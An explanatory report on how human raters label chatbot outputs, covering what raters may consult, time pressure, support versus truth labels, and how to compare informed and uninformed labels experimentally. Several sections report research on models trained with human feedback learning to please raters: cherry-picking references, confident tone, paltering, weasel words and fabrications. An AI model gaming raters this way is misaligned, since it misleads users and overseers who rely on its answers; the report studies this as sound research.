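# Letting human raters consult sources and experts when labelling data for AI

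## What do raters do, and what are they allowed to consult?

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. These people are called *raters* (also "annotators" or "labellers"), and each judgement they record is a *label*, such as that a statement is false, that a reply is rude, or that one answer is better than another. Developers use labels to train and test models. Some raters work only from what they already know, while others may search the web, read a document that comes with the task, or ask somebody. The rule varies between companies, and sometimes between questions on the same form, and it affects what a developer can learn from the label.

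Most raters work for contractors rather than for AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people in this market. Nearly all of them worked on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for instance by writing prompts or evaluating the output from other people's prompts.

### How a label is made and used

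The journalist Joseph Cox (2026) described the routine at OpenAI in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drawing on leaked instruction guides. The contractor reads a real user's prompt to ChatGPT, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses.

Apple's version has more steps. Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a leaked 170-page manual from January 2025 for people who rate a digital assistant. The rater first considers whether the user's request is clear and harmless, then gives each response separate scores for following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Finally, the rater compares two responses on a scale from "same" to "much better". The rating software blocks the top satisfaction score for any response that the rater has not marked fully truthful, so a rater's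 mistake about a fact can lower or inflate the satisfaction score and can reverse the comparison.

The path from label to model is easiest to follow in LaMDA, a conversational model that Google built before its better-known chatbots Bard and Gemini, because its makers published the recipe. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had five raters mark each response "yes", "no" or "maybe" for being sensible, specific and interesting. A response had a quality if at least three of the five said yes. Each verdict became a line of training text made up of the conversation, the response, the name of the quality and a 1 or a 0. From many thousands of such lines the model learned to predict how raters would judge a response that nobody had rated. When a user wrote to LaMDA, the model drafted several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and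 ranked the rest by the sum

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where P is the model's estimate of the probability that the response has the quality in question. The user saw the top-ranked reply. The team also used the predictions to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 for further training. The raters' judgements, right or wrong, therefore reached far beyond the items they had seen.

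When raters compare two responses, the developer usually trains a second model to predict which one they prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until it produces responses that the second model scores highly.

To test a model, raters label its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the share of good labels is the model's score. LaMDA, for example, scored 73.2 per cent for "groundedness", which means that raters could trace the claims to a known source in 73.2 per cent of its responses that made claims about the outside world. Three raters voted on each response.

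### Informed, uninformed and reference labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who Michael Jackson is, and the reply gives 1983 as the release date of the film *Moonwalker*. One rater half remembers the film, finds the date plausible and marks the reply accurate. This is an *uninformed label*, which a rater gives using only the item and what they already know. Another rater looks the film up, finds that it came out in 1988 and marks the reply inaccurate. This is an *informed label*, which a rater gives after consulting something beyond the item, such as a web search, supplied evidence or an expert. An uninformed label can still be correct, for example if a film historian remembers the release date and marks the reply inaccurate without looking it up.

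To say which rater did better, somebody has to decide what the right answer is. That answer is called the *reference label*, gold label or ground truth. The reference label is easy to settle in the *Moonwalker* case. In harder cases, it is itself the judgement of a person or panel, who consulted some things and not others.

The example comes from Google's guidelines for people rating Bard, which Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. The guidelines class the wrong date as "minor in the context" of the question, so a rater could have given the reply the same helpfulness score whether or not they had looked up the film. Looking things up changes a label only when the answer to the question on the form depends on what the rater finds.

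### From compulsory lookup to a quick search

For each statement LaMDA made, a rater decided whether it contained a claim that might need an outside source, whether the claim concerned anything beyond the persona the model was improvising, and whether it went beyond common sense. If any answer was no, the rater marked the statement "good" and moved on. Otherwise the rater had to research the claim with a retrieval system, a calculator and a translator. The retrieval system returned short ranked snippets, with web addresses for anything from the open web. The rater could then rewrite the statement based on a source and cite it. Thoppilan and colleagues gave raters the same interface that the model would later use, because they wanted the model to imitate the research as well as the verdict. In OpenAI's WebGPT, from the same period, the model attached references for raters to read.

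Even this rule let raters rely on memory in one case. They also reported whether they already knew a claim to be true, and if three different raters did, the team treated it as common knowledge that needed no lookup. In the terms above, such a label is uninformed, even though three raters agreed on it. This works well for the paper's example of a well-known fact, that horses have four legs, but less well for a popular misconception, which all three raters may believe.

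Apple's manual has two rules for truthfulness. For an ordinary question, a response is truthful if its facts are correct, and a claim that nobody can verify through a search or common sources does not count as truthful. If the user has supplied a passage, however, the response must use only that passage, and a response that adds a correct fact from elsewhere is "not truthful". Confirming that the added fact is correct therefore doesn't help the rater choose a label. A developer who pools the two kinds of "not truthful" labels mixes false statements with true ones that came from outside the passage.

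Google's 2023 guidelines for Bard were much looser than LaMDA's. Raters were to look out for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and when judging helpfulness they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check". Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. That defence is reasonable for questions about tone, but weaker for the guidelines' own example of a rater weighing evidence on the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The guidelines also let one rater search and the next rely on memory, and nobody can tell from the label alone which method a rater used.

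### The clock

Permission to search is of little use to raters who don't have time to do it. The documents that Alba saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. According to an Insider report from the same year, summarised in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, Google's raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot responses. Some said they ended up guessing on technical topics. One described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

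Workers were still making the same complaint two years later. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprinted in full a September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal. She spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Gemini and Google's AI-written search summaries. One rater who joined in early 2024 was given 30 minutes per task. About six months later, the rater had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more. Another worker was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor advised them to "just get the numbers done".

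At about 240 words a minute, two 500-word responses take a little over four minutes to read. If each contains ten checkable claims, which is a plausible assumption, the 30-minute timer leaves about a minute and a quarter per claim. The 15-minute timer leaves about half a minute, and the rater still has to decide on the scores. That is enough time to confirm the date of a film, but far too little to find and read a medical guideline. A rater can therefore have full permission to search and still label most claims from memory.

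These accounts come from a few workers, most of them anonymous, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to reporters. But the accounts agree across different contractors and years, and documents support them in the Bard case. Google disputed the workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for running over time, and said that the contractor Appen handled its own performance reviews. Not every rater has a three-minute limit. Nieman Lab described a freelance journalist who rates chat histories for Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, mostly in 30-minute blocks.

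### Skipping the item

A rater who cannot judge an item, and has no time to learn how, might do best to leave it to someone else. Until December 2024 the people rating Gemini at GlobalLogic could do this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays the story from TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance. Under the old rule, raters were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for it. The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed special consent forms. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the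 example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better able to judge it.

Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, so someone who doesn't understand cardiology can still usefully report that an answer is badly laid out. It also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems are working.

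The first reply is sound but limited. A partial rating does no harm if the rater leaves the accuracy score blank, or if whoever analyses the data reads the note and discounts the score. There is no public information on whether either happens. The reply also fits badly with the experience of at least one worker, a specialist rater in Bansal's investigation who reported getting several questions a day outside his competence. He had recently been told to check the accuracy of one on astrophysics and one on mathematics. Later sections of this report give evidence on how poorly lay raters judge specialist items.

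Flawed testing can also do harm, which weakens the second reply. If raters approve confident errors about heart drugs, the developer gets an inflated score and has less reason to look for the fault. The word "directly" also leaves room for considerable indirect influence. In 2023 Google told Alba that it collected ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models".

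### Colleagues and experts

Raters at GlobalLogic consult one another only after they have rated an item. Several people rate the same item, and if their ratings differ, they meet to resolve the difference. One worker complained that the more domineering rater tended to win.

Companies bring in expertise mainly by hiring experts as raters. GlobalLogic divides its staff into generalists and better-paid "super raters", who include small groups of specialists. By the workers' count, the super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000. beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, an extract from a 2026 Business Insider report, describes a wider shift from generalist labelling towards tasks that require field expertise or a postgraduate degree. Handshake AI, one company in this business, advertises rates of up to $500 an hour. None of these accounts describes a way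 for a generalist rater to put a question to an expert. Expert raters are also laypeople outside their own field, as when a cardiologist is given a prompt about tax law.

### AI tools

By 2026 raters were most likely to be tempted to consult another chatbot, and the rules on this are unusually clear. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a follow-up to the Project Lily story, quotes an internal document for contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. These reviewers may not use AI to review work or write comments, and the ban includes Grammarly and machine translation. They also may not use AI-detection software because, according to the document, it is unreliable. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it removes anyone it catches.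 Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed knew of people who had lost work for using AI, and one said it was the surest way to get thrown out.

The ban makes sense because OpenAI pays for human judgement, and a rater who pastes the task into a chatbot submits a machine's judgement as their own. But since May 2024 Google has placed AI-written summaries above some of its search results, so a rater who obeys the ban and runs an ordinary search may still read an AI's answer before reaching any source. Cox does not report how OpenAI's contractors should treat these summaries. It is also not public whether they may search at all, or for how long, although the Project Lily guide expects an excellent response to be accurate.

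### What is not public

Google publishes the rules for the people who rate its search results. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* says there are more than 10,000 of these raters and points readers to the full guidelines. For chatbots, the public depends on leaks, which soon go out of date. According to a Politico report discussed in AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy*, Apple revised its manual in March 2025, two months after the version described above. Apple denied any change of policy. It is not public whether Gemini's raters still work under the December 2024 skipping rule or the 15-minute timer. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, but what its reviewers may consult is not public either.

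## What does a label measure once the rater has looked something up?

Raters can label a claim "accurate" for different reasons. One thinks it sounds right, another has found it in the source the chatbot cited, and a third has searched the web and found good evidence for it. A specialist who chooses the same label is giving a professional opinion. Looking something up can therefore change what a label measures, as well as how likely it is to be correct.

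### Four questions behind one button

Suppose a 78-year-old asks a chatbot for the usual starting dose of a heart drug (invented for this example). The chatbot replies, without hedging, that it is 20 mg once a day, and cites a 2016 hospital leaflet that does give that dose. In 2023, however, the drug regulator cut the starting dose for people over 75 to 10 mg. A cardiologist would know this, and would also know that patients with weak kidneys, which are common at that age, should start on 5 mg. The cardiologist would therefore reject any reply that names one dose without mentioning a kidney test.

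A rater who consults nothing sees a precise figure, a confident tone and a citation, and marks the reply accurate. A rater told to check the citation opens the leaflet, finds 20 mg, and also marks the reply accurate. The second rater's mark is a *support label*, which records whether a given source backs a claim. A rater who searches finds the 2023 notice and marks the reply inaccurate. The cardiologist also marks it inaccurate.

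Now suppose the developer corrects the chatbot, so that it replies "10 mg" but still cites the old leaflet.

| What "accurate" records | "20 mg", citing the 2016 leaflet | "10 mg", citing the same leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| The claim sounds true | Yes | Yes |
| The cited source backs it | Yes | No |
| The evidence now available backs it | No | Yes |
| A specialist would agree | No | No |

If four raters each interpreted the button differently, both replies would score two out of four, and the developer would conclude that the correction had made no difference. Even the cardiologist's verdict is only an opinion, and another cardiologist might not have read the notice. This matters when a developer scores other raters against experts.

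Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement, so a team should define what it wants to measure before it writes the question. They also distinguish between causes of bad labels that look alike in the data, including error and ambiguity. The raters split on the heart drug because the question was ambiguous. Each correctly answered their own version of it, so rewriting the question would help, but telling them to be more careful would not.

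Many teams check their labels by measuring how often raters agree, but this would not expose the problem either. If every rater judged the first reply by how it sounded, they would all agree that 20 mg was accurate. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way.

### The case for judging answers by their references

Support labels are popular because it is much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) make the best-known argument for them in *WebGPT*. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer that cites them. Raters then compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references.

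Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and Nakano and colleagues note that judging one often takes expertise even with a search engine. Judging how well a few quoted passages support the claim is easier, and so is writing clear instructions for that task. Raters should therefore agree more often, and a developer should need fewer labels to train a model. References also make the process transparent, because a developer can inspect every search the model made and a user who doubts the answer can check the sources.

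Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned support into a precise test. For each sentence in an answer, their raters asked whether a typical reader would accept the statement "According to cited webpages", followed by the sentence. They also marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. The share of sentences with full support is the *citation recall*. The share of citations that do their job is the *citation precision*:

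(F + P) / N,

where N is the number of citations in the answer and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P counts the partial ones that were needed, meaning that the sentence's citations together back all of it and no single one does so alone. In four search chatbots of early 2023, recall averaged 51.5 per cent and precision 74.5 per cent.

Neither figure measures how many statements are true. Liu and colleagues borrow the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose editors require a source for each statement, and they note that it is not the same as factuality. Verifiability lets readers check a statement and decide whether to trust it. The 20 mg reply would get full marks for recall and precision because the leaflet fully supports it, while a correct reply with no citation would get zero for recall. The test requires a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", whereas LaMDA's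 raters could accept a claim without a source if three of them already knew it. That strictness makes sense if the aim is to let any reader check any statement, but it means that a low score can come from missing citations for obvious truths.

### The objection: models learn which references convince

Nakano and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own method, which is that it gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references. Their best system drafted 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a second model ranked highest. That second model had learned its ranking from about 16,000 of the raters' comparisons. If raters find a one-sided set of passages convincing, the ranking model learns to favour such sets, and choosing the best of 64 drafts makes them more likely to appear.

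The team saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In one answer, it agreed that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The team expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more contentious questions. They suggested debate as one remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

This objection is serious because a support label doesn't reflect evidence that the model left out. If raters trust hospital leaflets, a chatbot trained on their labels could learn to keep citing the 2016 leaflet and never mention the 2023 notice, and every support label on its answers would be correct. Nakano and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling raters to prefer trustworthy references. That helps, but raters must then decide whether a hospital leaflet is a trustworthy source on drug doses, which brings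 back some of the difficulty that references were meant to remove. The team admitted that not everyone would accept its rules on such matters.

### Two protocols from October 2026

To know what a label measures, a developer has to control, or at least record, what the rater consulted. Two recent studies did this in different ways.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked whether an automatic fact-checker was giving the right verdicts. Two of them labelled 300 claims from chatbot answers. They saw each claim in context with up to ten web search results and, for claims from biographies, up to ten extracts from the person's Wikipedia article. They were not allowed to use their own knowledge or run a search. They judged each claim separately against the web results and the Wikipedia extracts, choosing "Supported", "Not supported" or "Cannot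 tell from evidence". The last option was for evidence that did not address the claim or was vague, incomplete or contradictory. They also labelled whether each claim was relevant to the prompt, assuming it was true.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professionals judged 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. For each claim, they checked up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 web domains that the researchers had approved in advance. Raters who marked a claim "Supported" or "Refuted" had to record the link, the passage and the time. They did not need a link for "NotEnoughInfo" or for a claim that something had not happened, which counted as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event.

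The two protocols could give different labels to the 20 mg claim. If the search results include both the old leaflet and the new notice, a rater following Amatya and colleagues' rules must choose "Cannot tell from evidence", because the sources conflict. If the results include only the leaflet, the rater must choose "Supported", even if the rater is a pharmacist who knows the claim is wrong. The rule suits its aim of testing a fact-checker that sees the same evidence, but the resulting label doesn't establish whether the dose is correct.

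Under Niwa and colleagues' rules, raters read the pages in order and stop as soon as they can decide, so they may never reach the notice if the leaflet comes first. The researchers also excluded PDFs, which regulators use for much of their dosing information. But the recorded passage lets a reviewer see that the rater relied on a page from 2016. Each label also applies to a stated date. "Supported" is the right label for the claim if that date is in 2020, but not if it is in 2026. The answers to 46 per cent of the questions in the study could change over time, so a label without a date would often be hard to interpret.

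The two studies fit the prediction that raters agree more when they have less evidence to weigh. Amatya and colleagues' two raters saw up to ten search results per claim and agreed on whether the web evidence supported it for 78 per cent of claims, which is 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 50 claims, Niwa and colleagues gave two new raters only the claim and the passage that the original rater had quoted. The new labels matched each other and the original on 94 per cent of these claims. The claims and raters differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 94 per cent also measures only how consistently people read a given passage, not whether the original rater chose the right one.

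The choice of evidence can affect a model's score more than the developer's changes to the model do. Amatya and colleagues had the automatic checker judge the same biography claims twice, first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, the share of claims that passed fell by about twenty percentage points for models that answered at length, and the ranking of the models changed. Many of the failed claims were probably true but missing from the article, and the checker gives such claims the same label as false ones.

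Recording evidence takes time. Niwa and colleagues report that each judgement took about three minutes and that three raters cost about $7.50 per claim, even though the raters did not have to find the pages. A rater working on Gemini under the 15-minute timer has about half a minute per claim, by the rough estimate given earlier.

### What labels pick up when nobody checks

Raters who don't check an answer still have to label it, and the evidence suggests that they go by tone and presentation. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously and with uncertainty, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. Because the instructions might change the real number of errors, the researchers also carefully labelled a sample of 300 examples themselves. The crowd workers missed factual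 errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The clearest sign of bias was in the cautious answers, where the crowd workers reported more factual errors than in answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer.

The same study found that a bad overall impression of an answer can affect how raters judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues included answers that a chatbot had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's facts less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but raters still reported more factual errors in these answers. The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came from the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing and concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

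Citations can work in the same way as a confident tone. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who had typed a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and picked one. They then fitted a model of the form

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in number of citations),

with the difference in citations put on a standard scale. The estimate of β was 0.209, so answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used an AI system to check whether each cited page backed its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. On these figures, the leaflet would help the 20 mg reply about as much if it were about hospital parking.

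These results are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. The voters were also giving a preference, without instructions to judge accuracy. But Liu and colleagues found a related pattern with paid raters in 2023. The answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the worst citations. They suspected that answers copied closely from their sources had accurate citations but read less well.

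Such biases matter more once a developer trains on the labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of adjusting a chatbot to raters' preferences, rewards the chatbot for whatever pleases raters, even when it shouldn't please them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a test set called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements).

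*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made people approve a model's outputs more often while barely improving their correctness. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the rate at which they approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for answers and 18.3 for programs. The time limits applied to the people who tested the finished models, not to the feedback used to train them.

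This finding now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the model's fabrications became easier to identify as training to persuade went on, although the model itself became worse at recognising them. There is reasonable evidence that tone and citations sway raters who don't check, but it is unclear how much training makes errors harder to catch as a result.

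### When the first impression is what the developer needs

An uninformed label is the right one when a developer wants to know how an answer will strike people who won't look anything up. Nakano and colleagues used such labels when they compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions. Because they worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, they removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, who saw only minimal instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 per cent of the time.

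The team nevertheless put more trust in its other comparison, in which raters saw references and preferred WebGPT's answers to those of human researchers 56 per cent of the time. The raters behind the 69 per cent figure had no references, which made accuracy hard to judge, and their instructions were so minimal that it was unclear what they were judging, so the figure is good evidence that people like the answers but not that the answers are true.

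Uninformed labels are also useful for safety. A developer may want to know how many patients would believe the 20 mg reply. A rater who has read the 2023 notice can't show this, because they can no longer judge the reply as if they hadn't read it. The developer therefore needs an informed label to establish that the reply is wrong, and uninformed labels from other people to see how many accept it. The share of wrong answers that uninformed raters accept measures how misleading the chatbot is, but its accuracy depends on how closely the raters resemble the users. Nurses would make poor stand-ins for patients, and if many patients click on citations, the raters should be free to do so too.

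### Preferences are different

When a form asks which answer the rater prefers, there may be no correct label to look up. Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the winning answer in Search Arena as the correct one, because only the person who typed the question knows what they wanted. Three experts judged a sample of 100 votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Where the experts disagreed with the users, it need not mean that the users lacked information. Harvey and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters is not necessarily meaningful for preferences.

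Giving a person information can also change what they prefer, and whether that is an improvement depends on why the preference changed. If a rater prefers the 20 mg reply because they believe it is correct, then changes their mind after reading the regulator's notice, the new preference is clearly the better guide. But suppose a rater at first prefers a short, plain answer, and after half an hour of reading about kidney function prefers a long one full of caveats. The reading may have shown the rater what patients need, but it may also have made the rater less like the 78-year-old who asked. A developer has reason to use the later preference if they want to protect patients, and the earlier one if they want patients to read to the end of the answer.

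*RLHS* (2025) proposes informing people about the consequences of an answer rather than about its sources. A shopper asks a chatbot for advice and chooses a product. A model then simulates whether the product does what the shopper wanted, and the shopper, or an AI system playing the part, rates the advice after seeing the result. Immediate feedback rewards a chatbot for raising the shopper's hopes, which it can do by misleading the shopper. Waiting for the outcome should remove much of that reward. The approach suits cases where the goal is fixed in advance, such as buying a television with a particular feature. But it depends on the simulation being right, and it does not settle which preference should count when the information changes the goal itself.

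Developers can avoid some of this trouble by recording preferences separately from judgments of truth. Apple's rating software instead ties the satisfaction score to the truthfulness score. Developers could ask for the rater's preference, show the rater the evidence, ask again and keep both answers. The difference shows how much the preference depended on things the rater didn't know. Somebody still has to choose the evidence, and a rater who sees only the 2016 leaflet may prefer the 20 mg reply even more strongly.

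## How can informed and uninformed labels be compared fairly?

To find out how research affects labels, a developer can collect informed and uninformed labels for the same items and see which are better. This comparison can easily be misleading, because the raters who searched may be more patient than those who didn't, or the experts who grade the labels may have read the same web pages as the raters who searched.

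### Separate groups of raters

The usual design puts different raters in each condition. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), liberal and conservative crowd workers judged whether news-like articles, drawn from a set of 374, were misleading. Some only viewed the article, some also searched for evidence, and others reviewed evidence someone else had found. If raters are assigned to conditions at random, the groups should be alike on average, and any difference in their labels should come from consulting evidence.

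The groups also have to stay alike until the end, and research is tedious enough that some people quit. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five main experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles. In the fifth, 62 per cent of the people who had to search dropped out, against 20 per cent of the comparison group. The likely cause was a browser extension that recorded Google results and switched itself off if the rater left the results page within five seconds. The people who stayed looked similar across the two groups in traits such as age and income, but they may have differed in patience, and patient people probably judge articles more carefully whether or not they search.

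Entry tests can cause the same problem. In the 374-article experiment, raters had to qualify to take part, and the share who qualified differed between conditions.

### The same rater, before and after

In three of the five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, each rater labelled an article after reading it, then labelled it again after being told to search for evidence. This design compares each rater's two labels, so differences between raters cancel out. It also shows which labels changed and in which direction.

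Suppose raters judge 100 false claims, one each, before and after research (the figures are invented).

| | Right after research | Wrong after research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 60 to 55 per cent because nine right answers become wrong and four wrong answers become right. A developer who could prevent the nine errors without losing the four corrections would have 64 right answers. The table also shows why the two rates of change can mislead. If research had overturned 10 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, it would look neutral, but accuracy would still have dropped by two points because there were more right answers to lose. To break even here, research must correct wrong answers at one and a half times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

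Thirteen changes are also too few to prove much. A fair coin tossed thirteen times gives a split at least as lopsided as nine to four about 27 per cent of the time.

Two habits of raters complicate the before-and-after design. People like to be consistent, so someone who has just called an article false may stick to that whatever they find. This can hide an effect of searching, so Aslett and colleagues regard this design as the harder test. People also change their answers for no particular reason when asked again, which can look like an effect of searching. Researchers rarely measure how often this happens. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported whether raters gave the same label the second time.

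The solution is to have another group label everything twice without doing any research. If five of its right answers turn wrong and three of its wrong answers turn right, a second look alone lowers accuracy by two points, so the research accounts for only three of the five points lost in the table.

### Encouraging raters to search, or making them

Raters who are told to search may not do so, and raters in the comparison group may search without being asked, as some did in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. Both behaviours shrink the difference between the groups.

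Say that 30 per cent of raters search when nobody mentions it and 70 per cent search when the instructions encourage it. Accuracy is 60 per cent in the first group and 66 per cent in the second. The encouragement changed what 40 in every 100 raters did, but the six-point gain is an average over all 100. If the whole gain came from those 40, their accuracy must have risen by

6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 points.

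This figure applies only to people who search when encouraged and otherwise don't. A developer considering adding a line to the instructions that encourages searching should expect the six-point effect. The fifteen-point effect matters more to someone deciding whether to enforce searching, although enforcement would also reach people who ignored the encouragement, and searching may help them less.

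The division assumes that encouragement affects labels only by getting people to search, and that nobody searches less because of it. The first assumption may not hold. Aslett and colleagues told raters to use the highest-quality evidence they could find, then asked for their search terms, a link, and whether they trusted the source. A rater facing those questions might well reread the article more carefully. If two of the six points came from careful rereading, searching would account for four, and the corrected effect would be ten points rather than fifteen. Aslett and colleagues found similar effects in an additional experiment with different wording, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the wording but doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of effort. Asking the comparison group to write down a reason for each label would come closer to separating them.

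In their fifth experiment, the researchers made searching a condition of full payment and used the browser extension to check that participants did it. Requiring people to search removes most of the dilution, but 62 per cent of the searching group dropped out of this experiment.

### What the uninformed rater sees

Raters described as "uninformed" can have quite different amounts of information. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports experiments in which people were better at telling true news from false when they saw the full article rather than only the headline and opening lines, and also when they had information about the source. Comparing raters who see only the headline with raters who read the article and then search will therefore overstate the benefit of searching, because some of the improvement comes from reading the article. Both groups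 should see the same item with the same source information, and differ only in whether they do research.

### Which items, and how soon

If researchers pick claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, they will find that searching works well, because the debunking is on the first page of results. In most of their experiments, Aslett and colleagues instead used a rule fixed in advance to select articles. Each day, they took the most popular recent article from each of five groups of outlets, two mainstream and three low-quality. Raters usually received the articles within 48 hours of publication, when few professional fact-checks exist.

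Three to five months later, the team gave the articles from one experiment to new raters. In the 374-article experiment, raters also worked weeks to months after publication. Late ratings measure something different from early ones, because corrections and copies of the original story have had time to spread online. A developer whose chatbot discusses the day's news needs results from early ratings.

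Reference labels for old articles can also be out of date. The fact-checkers who supplied the labels for Aslett and colleagues judged each article around the time it came out, and the later experiment appears to have reused their verdicts. If the facts became clearer in the meantime, a rater who found the new evidence could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

The number of items matters as much as the number of ratings. The first experiment produced 2,275 ratings of only 13 false or misleading articles. If other dubious sites gave unusually strong support to two or three of those articles, those few could change the overall result. Aslett and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for ratings that shared an article or a rater. This guards against overconfidence in the average for these 13 articles, but it doesn't make them representative of false news in general.

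### Accuracy and agreement

The most obvious measure, the share of labels that match the reference labels, depends heavily on the mix of items. If searching made raters seven percentage points more likely to answer "true" whatever the claim, then in a set of 70 true claims and 30 false ones they would gain 4.9 right answers and lose 2.1, so searching would appear to help. With 30 true claims and 70 false ones, the same change would appear to hurt by the same amount. Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in both false news and much true news, which they could see only because they reported the two separately.

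How "could not determine" is counted also needs care. The study's main measure was whether a rater called a false article true, so it treated "false" and "could not determine" alike. This suits research on belief in misinformation, but it doesn't detect the loss when a rater correctly calls an article false, then searches and becomes unsure.

When there are no reference labels, researchers often measure agreement between raters instead. The 374-article experiment used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than between raters. It also measured how closely the average ratings from liberals and conservatives correlated. If they correlate more closely when raters do research, politics probably influences the labels less. Averages from larger groups vary less by chance and therefore correlate better, so the groups must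 be the same size in every condition.

Neither kind of agreement shows that the labels are right. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared crowd workers, experts and an AI model as judges of written summaries. A single crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other crowd workers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation, but the ratings of a panel of three experts correlated with the crowd's at 0.07 or less. The crowd's ratings depended partly on which article was being summarised and not detectably on which system had written the summary, so the crowd workers were agreeing about something other than the quality the experts were judging. The AI model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd, so anyone reporting its "agreement with humans" could get a much higher or lower figure by choosing which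 group to compare it with.

### Holding out one expert

For questions such as whether an article is misleading, the best available standard may be expert opinion, but experts also disagree. Agreement among the six professional fact-checkers who worked for Aslett and colleagues was only 0.42 after correcting for chance. A fair comparison has to account for the fact that no expert would score perfectly either.

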